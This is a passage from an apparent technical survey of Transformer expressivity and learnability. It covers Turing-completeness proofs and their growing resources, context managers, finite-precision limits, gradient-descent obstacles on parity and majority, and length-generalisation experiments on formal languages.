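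The 2021 version replaces unlimited precision with an explicit bound. If a Turing machine halts within $T(n)$ steps on inputs of length $n$, a Transformer can simulate it with at most $T(n)$ output tokens and position codes of about $\log T(n)$ bits.

### The same result through a recurrent network

Bhattamishra, Patel and Goyal (2020), in *On the Computational Power of Transformers and its Implications in Sequence Modeling*, give a shorter proof that Transformers are Turing-complete by showing that they can simulate recurrent networks. This is enough because Siegelmann and Sontag had already shown that a recurrent network can run any program by storing stacks in the digits of its numbers.

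Each output vector of their decoder contains the network's complete state, so the decoder never has to attend to outputs before the latest one. At each step, attention fetches the next input symbol, and the feed-forward part computes the next state from the old one. This takes one encoder layer and one decoder layer, with a single head.

This stores the memory in the digits of one vector instead of in the window. The output can then take infinitely many values, but Pérez and colleagues require every output to represent a letter of a finite alphabet. A language model has the same restriction, so it could not write this vector as a token.

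Bhattamishra and colleagues also prove completeness without position codes, using only a mask that hides later tokens. Their model tracks each symbol's share of the input so far. After the start marker, a and b, each has a share of 1/3. If the next symbol is another b, its share rises to 1/2, and the other two fall to 1/4. Only the newest symbol's share rises, so the model can identify that symbol without knowing its position. This also needs precision, because the rise at position $t$ can be as small as about $1/t^2$. By position 4,000, that is roughly the gap between neighbouring 32-bit floating-point numbers just below 1.

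### A fixed system and its context manager

In the proof by Pérez and colleagues, the window and the precision grow with the length of the run. Cui and colleagues argue that this changes what the theorem is about. They credit a 2024 blog post by Hessameddin Akhlaghpour, *Are Transformers Turing-Complete? A Good Disguise Is All You Need*. Akhlaghpour reviews the earlier proofs in chronological order and argues informally that many have hidden problems of this type.

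They define a fixed system as a combination of three things:

- a Transformer with a fixed window of $N$ tokens, fixed precision and fixed weights,
- a decoding rule that chooses the next token from the model's probabilities, such as always taking the most likely one,
- a context manager, which is the software that decides which tokens go into the window when the text no longer fits.

Cui and colleagues' definition of Turing-completeness requires that for every program there is one fixed system that runs it on inputs of any length. They examine 14 earlier works on Turing-completeness or the simulation of Turing machines. The constructions in all 14 need a window that grows with the input, the run or the memory used, and only two keep the precision constant. Cui and colleagues consider such results valuable as statements about resources, but they do not accept them as proofs that a fixed Transformer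 is Turing-complete.

A longer window doesn't always mean a different model. The formulas for softmax and rotary encodings apply to any number of tokens, so the same weights can run on 1,000 tokens or 10,000. But a model with a learned table of position vectors needs new entries for a longer window. Greater precision also requires a change, at least to the arithmetic the model runs on. Whether a proof describes one model or many therefore depends on what has to change as the problem grows.

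### How the context manager sets the memory

Cui and colleagues then hold the Transformer fixed and change only the manager. They limit the managers to simple operations, such as moving a window along a string or adding a token to its end, because a manager that could run Python programs would make the system Turing-complete whatever the model does.

When the window is nearly full, a summarising manager has the model summarise the old text, then replaces that text with the summary. Coding assistants such as Claude Code and Codex offer commands that work like this. The system's entire memory must fit into the window. Because that memory doesn't grow with the input, the system can recognise only regular languages.

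One language the system cannot recognize consists of strings with two identical halves separated by a #. When the system reaches the #, its only record of the first half is the contents of its window. If there are more possible first halves than possible window contents, two different first halves must leave the same contents in the window. If the second half then matches one of them, the system gives the same answer in both cases, and one of those answers is wrong.

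A window of a million tokens from a vocabulary of 200,000 can hold up to 17.6 million bits, so the argument guarantees a failure only when the first half is longer than 17.6 million bits. A summary of 10,000 tokens can hold at most about 176,000 bits of the text it replaces, however long that text was.

An appending manager treats the text as a queue. It passes the first $N$ tokens to the model, adds the model's output to the end and removes the first token. The queue is always as long as the input, so the system has linear space, meaning memory proportional to the input length. Cui and colleagues prove that such systems can compute exactly what a Turing machine can compute in linear space, and that a window of two tokens is enough. They rely on an earlier result about such queues by Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini.

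The Transformer only has to be able to compute any function of two tokens, and softmax does this without hard attention. One head gives the earlier token a weight of 0.73 and the later one 0.27, and the other head reverses the weights. Since the mixing proportions are known, the feed-forward part can solve for the two original tokens and look up the answer in a table. (If the two tokens are the same, both heads simply return that token.)

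Schuurmans and colleagues also showed that if the system may add up to two tokens per step, the queue can get longer than the input and the system is Turing-complete. Cui and colleagues sketch a way to produce every pair of output tokens, in which the manager runs the model twice per step and discards one of the tokens. They didn't prove that a Transformer with a two-token window can produce every pair in one pass.

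### Constant size, growing window

*Constant Bit-size Transformers Are Turing Complete* (Li and Wang, 2025) stores the queue in the context window. The number of weights and the precision are the same for every input length, and only the window grows.

Each token contains a tape symbol and a machine state. To write the next token, the model combines the symbol in the oldest token in its window with the state in the newest one. The oldest token then drops out. With a window of three tokens, this is enough to add 1 to a binary number. Write the number 3 as 1 1 0, with the lowest digit first, and let the state be "carry":

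1. The oldest symbol is 1 and the state is "carry", so the model writes 0 and keeps the carry.
2. The oldest symbol is again 1, so the model again writes 0 and keeps the carry.
3. The oldest symbol is 0, so the model writes 1 and drops the carry.

The window now contains 0 0 1, which represents 4. The model needs only one layer and one head. Its position code is 2 for the oldest token, 1 for the newest and 0 for the rest, and hard attention selects the 2. The top two scores differ by 1 at any window length, so softmax would make nearly the same selection in a window of a million tokens if the scores were multiplied by about 19.

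Li and Wang prove that a window proportional to $s$ gives such models exactly the power of a Turing machine with memory proportional to $s$. In their proof, the Transformer imitates the machine's queue, and a Turing machine simulates the Transformer by storing the last $s$ tokens and recomputing each forward pass.

So the window has to grow with the memory a computation uses, not with its running time. Many puzzles, including Sokoban, need little memory, but researchers believe they take a very long time to solve. A log in the style of Pérez and colleagues would need a window as long as the whole run.

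This construction needs a much longer chain of thought. Moving the machine's head one cell to the left can require passing the whole queue of $s$ cells through the window once, so each machine step can take about $s$ tokens. A program that uses 1,000 cells for a million steps could need around a billion tokens. Later work reduced this to about $s^c$ tokens per step, where $c$ can be any positive number if the model has enough heads and layers. With $c = 1/2$, a queue of 1,000 cells would take about 32 tokens per step instead of 1,000, ignoring constant factors.

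Other proofs rely on growth in other resources. Merrill and Sabharwal's 2024 construction uses precision that grows with the logarithm of the run's length. Cui and colleagues list a proof for softmax attention, by Jiang, Hahn and colleagues, that assumes exact arithmetic. Brösamle and Eckstein keep the precision low but let the network get deeper and wider.

| Proof | What stays fixed | What grows |
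|---|---|---|
| Pérez and colleagues | Weights, width, depth | Window, by one token per machine step; precision, with the logarithm of the running time |
| Merrill and Sabharwal (2024) | Width, depth | Window, by one token per step; precision, with the logarithm of input length plus steps |
| Jiang and colleagues | Width, depth | Window, by one token per step; no limit on precision |
| Li and Wang | Weights, width, depth, precision | Window, with the memory used; the position code changes with it; up to about $s$ tokens per machine step |
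| Successor to Li and Wang | Width, depth, precision | Window, with the memory used; about $s^c$ tokens per machine step |
| Brösamle and Eckstein | Precision, in practice (bfloat16 is enough for any realistic window) | Window; depth and width, with its logarithm |

Qiao and colleagues prove that a fixed softmax decoder cannot do arithmetic at every length, even with unlimited precision, if it chooses every token by a fixed margin and its attention scores stay within a fixed range. The theorem is compatible with the softmax proof, but any softmax model that can run every program must violate at least one of these conditions, for example by letting its margin shrink as the text gets longer.

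### Why a finite-precision Transformer is not Turing-complete

Qiao and colleagues also prove that no decoder with fixed precision and rotary positions can do arithmetic on expressions of every length. This seems to contradict Li and Wang, whose models have fixed precision too.

Pérez and colleagues had already concluded that their encoder-decoder design is not Turing-complete at fixed precision, because swapping input tokens that share a position code does not change the output.

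A decoder's mask gives it more information about order, so it needs a separate argument. Li and Cotterell proved that, at constant precision, a decoder without position codes recognises only regular languages in one pass, and Jerad and colleagues found the same for position codes that repeat. A finite-state machine can therefore read the context and predict the model's next token.

Such a model still recognises only regular languages when it uses chain of thought. The machine's state after reading the input determines the next token, and that token and the current state determine the next state. Everything the model writes therefore depends only on the state at the end of the input. If the finite-state machine has 1,000 states, the model either stops within 1,000 tokens or repeats itself forever. Evaluating arithmetic expressions requires keeping track of brackets nested to any depth, and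 no finite-state machine can do that.

Li and Wang's model avoids this conclusion because its position code has to mark the token exactly $s - 1$ places back, so a window of a different length needs a different code. For any single value of $s$, their decoder is also a finite-state machine, but with three tape symbols and a window of 1,000 tokens, the queue alone has about $10^{477}$ possible contents.

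The two theorems differ in whether the position code can change with length. Li and Wang prove that for every program and every amount of memory, some position code lets a model of constant size run the program. Qiao and colleagues prove that no single fixed-precision model with a fixed position code is right at every length. Li and Wang count the weights in the model's size but not the position code. Specifying $s$ takes only about 20 bits for a window of a million tokens, but that number grows with the window.

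### Agents with an external memory

The other way to escape the limit is to give the fixed model memory outside the window, as the appending manager does with its queue. Qiao and colleagues construct such an agent by combining a finite-precision Transformer with external memory.

Cui and colleagues describe a similar 2023 proposal by Dale Schuurmans, in which a fixed language model reads from and writes to a memory. Schuurmans showed experimentally that a real language model could carry out every single-step operation of a Turing-complete programming language, but he didn't prove how a Transformer's weights would do this.

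In systems like these, the memory supplies the unlimited storage, and the model only has to carry out each small step correctly. Qiao and colleagues tested their agent on 1,300 arithmetic expressions with 1 to 30 operators. A fully bracketed expression with 30 operators and single-digit numbers has 121 characters, which fits easily into any current context window. A test at these lengths can show how reliably the agent carries out its steps, but not whether its memory is unlimited or merely large enough.

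### Real computers are finite too

One defence of the completeness theorems is that a laptop also has finite memory. Strictly speaking, a laptop is a finite-state machine and can recognise only regular languages, but people call it general-purpose because the same processor can run longer computations if someone adds memory. A completeness theorem for Transformers can be read in the same way, as a statement of which resource has to grow. In Li and Wang's theorem, that resource is the context window, which has to grow in proportion to the memory the program uses.

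The comparison works best for the queue systems. With the appending manager, the queue can grow without changing the Transformer, much like adding a disk to a computer. Li and Wang's model comes close, because only its position code has to change.

Computers also need growing precision to address more memory, although nobody has to rebuild a processor for every longer program. A 32-bit address can distinguish about 4.3 billion bytes, and making full use of larger memories required processors with longer addresses. For both a computer and a Transformer that numbers its positions, address length must grow with the logarithm of the memory size. A Turing machine needs no addresses, because its head moves one cell at a time, and a queue needs none either.

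The comparison is less convincing for how the amount of memory is chosen. A program on a laptop can allocate more memory while it runs, but Li and Wang's model needs a value for $s$ before it starts. Pérez and colleagues note, in discussing another architecture, that one can't always work out beforehand how much memory a computation will need. Software around the model could restart it with a window twice as long whenever it runs out of memory, but that software then becomes part of the system.

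When its memory is full, a computer can move data to a disk and later read back exactly what it stored. A context manager that summarises old text can't do this, because the original is gone and a later step may need a detail that the summary left out. An assistant that saves notes to files and rereads them is closer to a computer in this respect, provided the files keep everything it will need.

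Language models and processors differ most in reliability. The proofs assume that every step is correct, which is nearly true of a processor. A language model that makes an uncorrected mistake on average once in a million tokens has only about a 37% chance of getting through a million tokens without one. The simulation that needs a billion tokens would require an error rate of about one in a hundred billion tokens to finish correctly 99% of the time.

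## Whether training finds the weights a theorem says exist

In all the constructions so far, a person chose the weights. Training instead starts from random weights and adjusts them by gradient descent. At each step, a program measures how wrong the model is on some examples (the loss), calculates which small change to the weights would reduce the loss fastest, and makes that change. An existence theorem proves that suitable weights exist, but not that gradient descent will find them.

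*Parity, Sensitivity, and Transformers* (2026) distinguishes two reasons why training might fail on a task. Either no weights compute the function, or suitable weights exist but a rugged loss landscape keeps gradient descent from reaching them. An existence theorem rules out only the first reason.

### Isolated, large and fragile weights

The solution in the two-layer model for PARITY is so isolated that a tiny error in one output bias breaks it on long inputs. Qiao and colleagues' probability-zero theorem extends this point to a class of problems.

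Other solutions are very far from the initial weights. With position codes $i/n$, attention needs a scaling factor of about $1.9 \times 10^{13}$ to select one position among a million, or about four million in each of the query and key matrices. Adam, a standard version of gradient descent, changes each weight by roughly the learning rate per step, so at a typical rate of 0.001, reaching four million would take more than four billion steps. The gradient also shrinks along the way, because once one position has nearly all the attention, changing the scores barely changes the output.

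Small changes to the weights can also break a solution. Suppose a network multiplies its input by 100 weights in turn, all equal to 1, and answers yes if the result is above 0.5. If every weight drops by 0.7%, an input of 1 gives 0.495 and the answer flips. This example is adapted from *Statistically Meaningful Approximation* (Wei, Chen and Ma, 2022). The paper's remedy is to round after each multiplication, so that anything above 2/3 becomes 1. Every weight can then drop by almost a third without changing the answer.

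Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022), in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*, showed that some setting of BERT's weights solves a set of logic problems perfectly, and then trained BERT on such problems. The trained model was almost perfect on new problems from the same distribution but failed on other distributions over the same set of problems. They conclude that BERT had learned statistical features that correlate with the answers, and that no one can remove all such features from the data at once.

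### Counting the examples as well as the weights

Wei and colleagues wanted an expressivity claim that also says something about learning. They call a family of networks a statistically meaningful approximation of a class of target functions, with sample complexity $n$, if it meets a stronger condition than containing a good network for each target:

- There is a training loss such that, for every target in the class, the following happens with probability at least 0.99. Someone draws $n$ random inputs, labels them with the target, and picks the network in the family with the lowest loss on them. That network has error at most $\epsilon$ on new inputs.

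The loss may depend on the network's weights as well as its answers, so it can penalise fragile solutions.

Some proofs store a large look-up table in the digits of a single weight, but training can't learn an arbitrary table accurately without seeing most of its entries. Suppose one weight stores the answers to a million yes-or-no questions, and its digits can be set to give any possible table. After 1,000 examples, the other 999,000 answers could still be anything, because all tables that match the examples have the same training loss. To get the error down to 1%, the examples have to cover about 98% of the table, since the network can only guess the rest and gets about half of those wrong. Unlimited precision therefore lets a smaller network represent the table but doesn't reduce the number of examples needed to learn it.

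For their positive results, Wei and colleagues use a loss based on the all-layer margin. For a given input, this is the size of the smallest change to the network's weights that makes its answer wrong. If every answer has a margin of at least $\gamma$, then the number of examples needed is, up to logarithmic factors, at most

$$\frac{1}{\epsilon^2}\left(\frac{\alpha^2 \log p}{\gamma^2} + 1\right)$$

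where $p$ is the number of weights and $\alpha$ limits the sum of their absolute values. Adding weights costs little, since $p$ appears only inside a logarithm. But an answer stored in the thousandth binary digit of a weight has a margin of about $2^{-1000}$, which makes the bound useless.

Their main theorem shows that transformers approximate, in the new sense, the class of Turing machines with at most $k$ states, an alphabet of $a$ symbols and a running time of at most $T$ steps. The number of examples needed is polynomial in $k$, $a$ and $\log T$. For a million steps, $\log_2 T$ is only about 20. Existing bounds for the earlier constructions would grow at least in proportion to $T$.

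The construction follows Pérez and colleagues, with changes that keep the margin large:

1. Positions are binary numbers, so the model never has to compare tiny fractions.
2. To find the last step that wrote on a tape cell, the model determines that step's number one bit at a time, which takes about $\log T$ attention layers.
3. All intermediate values should be 0 or 1, and a rounding function between layers corrects any that drift.

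The decoder still runs for $T$ steps and passes its whole output vector to the next step, so it isn't a language model that generates tokens.

The definition is less strict than it looks, because it allows any loss, including one that rejects every network outside a hand-picked list. There are at most about $10^{81}$ Turing machines with ten states and four symbols. If the list has one network for each, about 19,000 examples are enough to find a network with at most 1% error, even if the networks use unlimited precision. Searching that list would be infeasible, but the definition doesn't require a practical search. The all-layer margin excludes fragile constructions that simulate Turing machines, which the definition alone does not.

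Wei and colleagues acknowledge that optimisation problems can remain, and that minimising their loss exactly is computationally intractable. Another of their theorems shows that ordinary feed-forward networks approximate all logic circuits of a given size in the new sense, with a number of examples polynomial in that size. But if secure encryption is possible, some small circuits produce outputs that no efficient program can tell from random ones. The examples would contain enough information to identify such a circuit, but no efficient training method could use it.

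### Hidden parities and hidden majorities

Kim and Suzuki (2024) proved in *Transformers Provably Solve Parity Efficiently with Chain of Thought* that any gradient-based method with finite precision needs many steps to learn a parity function from the labels alone. The input is a string of $d$ bits, and the label is the parity of $k$ of them, but the learner doesn't know which $k$.

Gradient descent is poor at finding a hidden subset of bits from their parity because the parities of two different subsets agree on exactly half of all inputs. A wrong guess therefore gives no hint about the right subset, even if the two differ in a single bit. With 50 hidden bits out of 100, there are about $10^{29}$ possible subsets. Averaged over all inputs, the gradient for the right subset typically differs from the average gradient for all subsets by at most about $3 \times 10^{-15}$ of the size of the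 model's own gradient. 32-bit arithmetic loses a difference that small, so gradient descent moves in practically the same direction whichever subset is right.

In *Provable Failure of Language Models in Learning Majority Boolean Logic*, Chen, Shi and colleagues (2025) set out to prove the same for majority, which Transformers can express. The label is now 1 if at least half of the $k$ hidden bits are 1, and −1 otherwise, with $k$ proportional to $d$. Their theorem covers any differentiable model trained for polynomially many steps on gradients with a small error. Under the theorem, the mean squared error is at least $1 - O(d^{-c})$ for a constant $c$ with polynomially many examples, and at least $1 - e^{-\Omega(d)}$ with exponentially many. A model that always outputs 0 has an error of 1, so the theorem would mean that training does almost no better than that.

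The proof has a serious error. It treats the product of two different hidden majorities as a fair coin flip. This holds for parities but not for majorities that share bits. Two 50-bit subsets of a 100-bit string typically share 25 bits, and their majorities agree on about two thirds of inputs. If 60 of the 100 bits are 1, about 97% of all 50-bit subsets contain more 1s than 0s.

The theorem is also false as stated. If half the bits are hidden, a learner can ignore its training data and always output half of the majority of the whole string. For long strings its error is about 0.75, well below the theorem's lower bound. If $k = d$, there is only one possible subset, so there is nothing to find. The 2025 result therefore doesn't establish that gradient descent fails on majority. Kim and Suzuki's theorem for parity doesn't depend on the faulty step.

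### What random Transformers compute

PARITY over the whole string has no hidden subset, so it needs a different explanation. Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, look for one in the initial weights. They use sensitivity, the number of bits in a string that would each change the answer if flipped alone.

| Function | Sensitivity of a string of length $N$ | Strings with sensitivity zero | Trained models at length 100 |
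|---|---|---|---|
| PARITY | Always $N$ | None | Did not learn it |
| FIRST (is the first bit 1?) | Always 1 | None | Learned it perfectly |
| MAJORITY | About $N/2$ near a tie, otherwise 0 | Almost all | Learned it perfectly |

Their main theorem concerns a softmax encoder with $L$ layers and vectors of $D$ coordinates, whose weights come at random from a bounded region. With probability 1, for all sufficiently long inputs, at least

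$$N^{\frac{D-1}{2L} - 5}$$

strings have sensitivity zero. A function with fewer such strings, such as PARITY or FIRST, is therefore out of reach of almost every setting of the weights once inputs are long enough. The theorem requires the model to answer with a fixed margin.

As in Hahn's lemma, flipping one bit changes an average over $N$ positions by only about $1/N$. Layer normalisation divides a vector by the spread of its coordinates, so it can make up for this only if the coordinates are all almost equal. If random biases between −1 and 1 shift a vector of 64 coordinates, the chance of a spread below 0.01 is at most about $10^{-69}$. The weights that would make a single bit matter in a long string therefore fill a tiny part of weight space.

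Kövér and colleagues show that this bias doesn't just reflect how common such functions are. If a separate coin flip decided the answer for each string, the expected number of strings with sensitivity zero would be 1, and the chance of having none would be about 37%.

The theorem starts to apply only at long lengths. For a model with 6 layers and 512 coordinates, it implies that about $N^{37.6}$ strings of length $N$ have sensitivity zero. At length 100 that would be $10^{75}$ strings, but only about $10^{30}$ binary strings of that length exist. The theorem therefore can't hold below about 310 bits, and it may start to hold only at much greater lengths. At any single length, a model that answers correctly by a positive margin still does so after small enough changes to its weights, so the set of weights that work has some volume, however small.

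The theorem also assumes layer normalisation without the small term that real software adds to the divisor. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this term, any fixed model eventually fails on every non-constant function, including MAJORITY. So the theory doesn't separate MAJORITY from PARITY for deployed models. They conjecture that MAJORITY occupies a region with positive volume under exact normalisation.

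Kövér and colleagues ran their experiments on strings of 100 bits, with a small constant in the normalisation. For each of four ways of choosing starting weights, they drew 500 random Transformers with 2 to 6 layers and measured sensitivity on samples of 10,000 strings. Almost all the strings had a sensitivity of zero or close to it. They then trained models on 10,000 examples of each function. Models trained on PARITY became more sensitive than random ones, but didn't reach the correct value of 100 for every string. They also tried majorities and parities of 5, 10, 20 or 50 chosen bits, and report patterns like those for the full functions. Majorities of 50 bits out of 100 are the kind of target that would be unlearnable under the faulty theorem.

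These experiments support the claim that training starts near insensitive functions and has trouble leaving them, but the theorem covers only random weights. Kövér and colleagues argue that if training worked like Bayesian inference, which reweights the random starting models by how well they fit the data, it could never reach a region with zero volume. They acknowledge that training isn't exactly like that. FIRST shows why the difference matters, since models learn it easily at length 100 even though the theorem applies to it just as it does to PARITY.

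### Writing an algorithm into the weights

Neural compilation translates an algorithm directly into weights, which gives researchers a known solution to compare with trained ones. *Mind The Gap* (Saldyt and Kambhampati, 2025) does this for graph attention networks, in which each node of a graph attends only to its neighbours. These networks are closely related to Transformers, and a decoder is a special case where each token's neighbours are itself and the tokens before it.

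The three algorithms studied were breadth-first search, which explores a graph level by level; depth-first search, which follows one path to its end before backtracking; and Bellman–Ford, which finds shortest paths by repeatedly updating every node's distance.

The compiled network for Bellman–Ford has about 500 parameters and four numbers per node: the distance so far, whether the search has reached the node, the previous node on the path, and the node's own label. Softmax with very large weights picks the neighbour that gives the shortest path, and the compiled solutions are exact.

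| Average accuracy | Breadth-first | Depth-first | Bellman–Ford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard training, 128 numbers per node | 94.8% | 11.8% | 86.6% |
| The same without the algorithm's intermediate states | 98.7% | 16.5% | 90.1% |
| Four numbers per node, adapted architecture | 93.3% | not tested | 74.4% |
| Best of 1,024 random starts in the previous row | 99.3% | not tested | 88.8% |

The first two rows come from tests on larger graphs than those used in training. On graph sizes seen in training, even depth-first search reached about 99%, so longer inputs account for much of its failure.

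The networks with four numbers per node give the clearest comparison, because Saldyt and Kambhampati know that perfect weights exist at that size. Training did not reach them from any of the 1,024 starting points. When training began at the perfect compiled weights, average accuracy fell to about 81% for one algorithm and 82% for the other, with large differences depending on the order of the data. Plots of the loss show it rising more steeply around the compiled weights than around the learned ones. This fits the idea that gradient descent on noisy samples of the data settles in broad valleys and drifts out of narrow ones.

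Trained networks could reach high accuracy without finding the textbook algorithm. Their attention patterns resembled the compiled ones only in the first few steps, and the networks predicted the algorithm's intermediate states well only early on.

Saldyt and Kambhampati propose that gradient descent best learns shallow, highly parallel algorithms. Breadth-first search is one, while researchers believe that depth-first search is inherently sequential. To check that longer training records didn't cause the gap between them, they made breadth-first search visit one neighbour at a time, and it still reached 92.9%. Simplifying the record for depth-first search left it at 11.7%. Three algorithms are little evidence for such a general hypothesis. They also present compiled weights only for breadth-first search and Bellman–Ford, so the depth-first result shows that training failed, but they don't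 give weights that would have succeeded.

### Larger models, other training and chain of thought

One reply to all these results is that a target is unlearnable only for a particular model and training method, and the compilation study partly supports this. Average accuracy on Bellman–Ford with the standard architecture was 39% with four numbers per node and 87% with 128. A network can need far more parameters to learn a function than to compute it, but under Wei and colleagues' bounds, the extra width need not require many more examples.

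Making the model larger doesn't by itself solve the hidden parity problem, because the gradient is still almost the same whichever subset is right, unless the gradient is enormous. Adding depth doesn't always help either. Wei and colleagues cite work by Malach and others showing that, in several settings, gradient descent can't train a deep network to compute a function that shallow networks can't approximate.

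Chain of thought helps much more, and the best evidence is in Kim and Suzuki's own paper. They trained a one-layer Transformer to write out intermediate parities before the answer, and included these in the loss. With teacher forcing, where the model is given the correct earlier steps during training, it can learn parity in a single gradient update. It can also learn efficiently without teacher forcing if extra training data is used to check that its steps are consistent.

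Suppose each intermediate result is the parity of two earlier values. With 100 bits and 49 intermediate results, training has at most about 11,000 pairs to choose from at each step, compared with $10^{29}$ subsets if it had to find all the relevant bits at once. Each step is also easy for a Transformer to compute. If the two values are 1 or −1, attention can average them, and the average is 0 exactly when they differ. This agrees with a 2024 conjecture, described in *Putting Transformer Theories to the Test* (2026), that Transformers can do better than guessing on a function only if the number of input tokens that matter stays roughly constant as the input grows.

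The result for depth-first search may not carry over to Transformers either. *Transformers Provably Learn Graph Search* (2026) proves that two-layer Transformers learn depth-first search on arbitrary directed graphs and generalise to graphs they haven't seen. The proof uses gradient flow, an idealised gradient descent with infinitely small steps. So a sequential algorithm isn't necessarily unlearnable, although a proof for idealised training is only weak evidence of how often ordinary training succeeds.

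Intermediate steps don't always help. In the compilation study, all three algorithms did slightly better without them. In the parity proof, the intermediate labels help by revealing the hidden subset a little at a time, so whoever writes them must already know the subset the learner is trying to find.

Chain of thought also changes which weights training has to find. A model that learns to combine two bits at a time hasn't learned to compute the parity of a whole string in one pass, so its success doesn't show that the one-pass weights are learnable. Training can still fail when each step is simple. In SpamLang, the model only had to repeat the previous symbol, but training failed with the largest vocabularies.

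## Which theorems predicted what trained models did

A theorem about what an architecture can compute doesn't by itself predict what a trained model will do, because training can fail to find weights that exist. Researchers look for a connection with a length-generalisation test, in which they train a small model to recognise a formal language on strings up to some length and then test it on longer ones. Accuracy on the longer strings is better evidence that the model has learned the rule, since it can get short strings right by memorising them or using a shortcut. If a theorem is a good guide, models should pass on the languages that, according to the theorem, one set of weights can recognise at every length, and fail on the others.

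If a trained model passes the test, then weights that work up to the longest test length exist and training found them. If it fails, either no such weights exist or training didn't find them, and the result doesn't show which.

### Twelve languages

Li and Cotterell ran this test on their own theorem, which describes exactly what a constant-precision softmax decoder without position codes can recognise. They trained each model, with 5 layers and vectors of 64 coordinates, on a million batches of 128 strings of up to 40 symbols, and tested it on 512 strings at each length from 41 to 500. They trained 15 models per language, using five random seeds at each of three learning rates, and counted the language as learned if at least one model got every test string right. They also trained an LSTM, a recurrent network that can count, to check that the data were good enough to learn from.

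The languages come from five classes, each contained in the one above it. According to the theorem, the transformers it covers can recognize only the smallest class, the left-deterministic polynomials. The table gives the accuracy of the best run, with the average over all runs in brackets.

| Class | Strings that belong to the language | Transformer | LSTM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counter languages | Some a's, then equally many b's | 83.3% (53.6%) | 100% (86.9%) |
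| Regular | Even number of b's (PARITY) | 52.1% (50.6%) | 100% (100%) |
| Star-free | Balanced brackets, nested at most two deep | 83.4% (64.2%) | 100% (99.3%) |
| Star-free | Repetitions of ab | 87.7% (71.5%) | 100% (88.8%) |
| Star-free | An a directly followed by a b somewhere | 62.1% (57.9%) | 100% (100%) |
| Unambiguous polynomials | No $b_0$ before the last a, no $b_1$ after it | 90.0% (71.1%) | 100% (100%) |
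| Unambiguous polynomials | Last symbol is b | 64.8% (57.3%) | 100% (100%) |
| Left-deterministic polynomials | An a, with a b anywhere later | 100% (98.3%) | 100% (99.7%) |
| Left-deterministic polynomials | At least one a | 100% (88.8%) | 100% (93.0%) |
| Left-deterministic polynomials | No $b_0$ before the first a, no $b_1$ after it | 100% (97.3%) | 100% (100%) |
| Left-deterministic polynomials | A similar rule with two landmarks | 100% (100%) | 100% (100%) |
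| Left-deterministic polynomials | First symbol is b | 100% (99.4%) | 100% (100%) |

The Transformer passed on all five languages that are expressible under the theorem and on none of the other seven. It learned "first symbol is b" but not "last symbol is b", and the rule about the first a but not the one about the last a, though the rules in each pair look equally easy. Automata need three states for the rule about the last a and only two for the rule about the first, which could have explained that failure. Li and Cotterell therefore added a version with two landmarks, which also needs three states, and the models learned it in every run.

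Li and Cotterell repeated the experiment on three of the languages with models that predict the next symbol. The best models for the two left-deterministic languages never predicted an impossible symbol. For the rule about the last a, the best model reached 98.3% and the average was 73.6%. They then tried to read the automaton's current state off the models' internal vectors with a simple classifier. The states formed separate clusters for the two left-deterministic languages but overlapped for the third.

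### A limit that was never reached

This agreement is puzzling because the theorem relies on the rounding of attention weights, and the test strings were far too short for rounding to have any effect. Li and Cotterell point this out, and present it as a sign that the models were no more powerful than the theorem allows, even under favourable conditions.

But the theorem doesn't rule anything out at these lengths. For example, a model can check whether the last symbol is b by first finding the last position. Under the strict mask, the first position has nothing to attend to, so the model can mark it. Each later position $n$ can then average that mark over all earlier positions, which gives $1/(n-1)$. This value is smallest at the last symbol, so the end marker can attend to the position with the smallest value. In a string of 500 symbols, the last two values differ by about four millionths,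 so multiplying the scores by half a million gives the last symbol at least 86% of the weight, which is within the precision of 32-bit arithmetic.

The same calculation suggests why training didn't end up there. A factor of about 3,000 is enough for strings of 40 symbols, but on a string of 500 it gives the last symbol only about 1% of the weight. A model that solved the training set this way would fail the test, and nothing in the training data would push the factor higher. "First symbol is b" needs no such factor, because the same moderate weights work at both lengths. So the theorem may sort these languages correctly because it separates rules that one modest set of weights can follow at every length from rules that need rescaling as strings grow. Rounding would then have little to do with the theorem's success. This is a conjecture, but it would explain why a limit at $10^{38}$ positions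 matches failures at 500.

One of Li and Cotterell's smaller experiments shows that a model can fail as a theorem predicts, but for a different reason than the theorem gives. They compared the strict mask with the common non-strict mask, which lets each position attend to itself, on strings that start with bb. The best run was perfect with the strict mask and reached 95.8% with the non-strict mask, where the average was 74.4%. They attribute the gap to the first two b's getting identical vectors under the non-strict mask, so the model can't tell them apart.

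The two b's have identical vectors, but the model doesn't need to tell them apart. It can mark every b that has no symbol other than b before it, then let the end marker attend equally to the marked b's and to itself. The end marker's attention to itself is then 1/2 after one leading b and at most 1/3 after two or more. Two layers are enough, and the same weights can work for every length in the range tested. The non-strict models could therefore have computed the answer, so their failure was a failure of training.

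The test also counts any accuracy below 100% as a failure, which Li and Cotterell list among their limitations. A model with 87.7% accuracy on repetitions of ab, which had clearly learned something useful, therefore fails just as a model with 52.1% on PARITY does, though the latter was close to guessing.

### What counting adds

Other researchers have found that Transformers do generalise on some languages in the upper half of that table. *Quantitative Generalization Bounds for Multi-Layer Transformers* (Henry, Rizvi-Martel and Hahn, 2026) cites evidence of this for MAJORITY and for brackets of bounded depth. Both need exact counting and have programs in C-RASP.

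A C-RASP program computes a value at every position of a string. It can check which symbol stands there, count the earlier positions (and the current one) at which some condition held, add and compare such counts, and combine the results with "and" and "not". The program for repetitions of ab needs two checks:

1. At every position, the number of a's so far minus the number of b's so far is 0 or 1.
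2. At the end, the two numbers are equal.

These programs correspond exactly to Transformers that round their activations to a fixed number of bits but compute attention precisely enough to spread it over the whole input. Li and Cotterell's theorem covers models that also round inside attention, and those can count only up to a threshold.

*A Formal Framework for Understanding Length Generalization in Transformers*, by Huang and colleagues, also relies on C-RASP. Its idealised learner considers the Transformers that give correct answers for all strings up to length $i$ and picks one that scores well on a measure favouring small, simple models. If the language has a C-RASP program, then once $i$ is large enough, the learner picks a Transformer that is correct on strings of every length. The theorem covers only this idealised learner, but a series of experiments has found that models trained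 in the ordinary way also tend to generalise on languages inside C-RASP and to fail on languages outside it.

*Algebraic Decomposition Theory for Transformer Length Generalization* (Yang, Veseli and colleagues, 2026) works out which regular languages have C-RASP programs and gives an efficient procedure for deciding whether a given language has one. The theory therefore yields predictions that could turn out to be wrong. One example compares two languages that look almost the same, strings built from the blocks ab and bbaa and strings built from ab and aabb.

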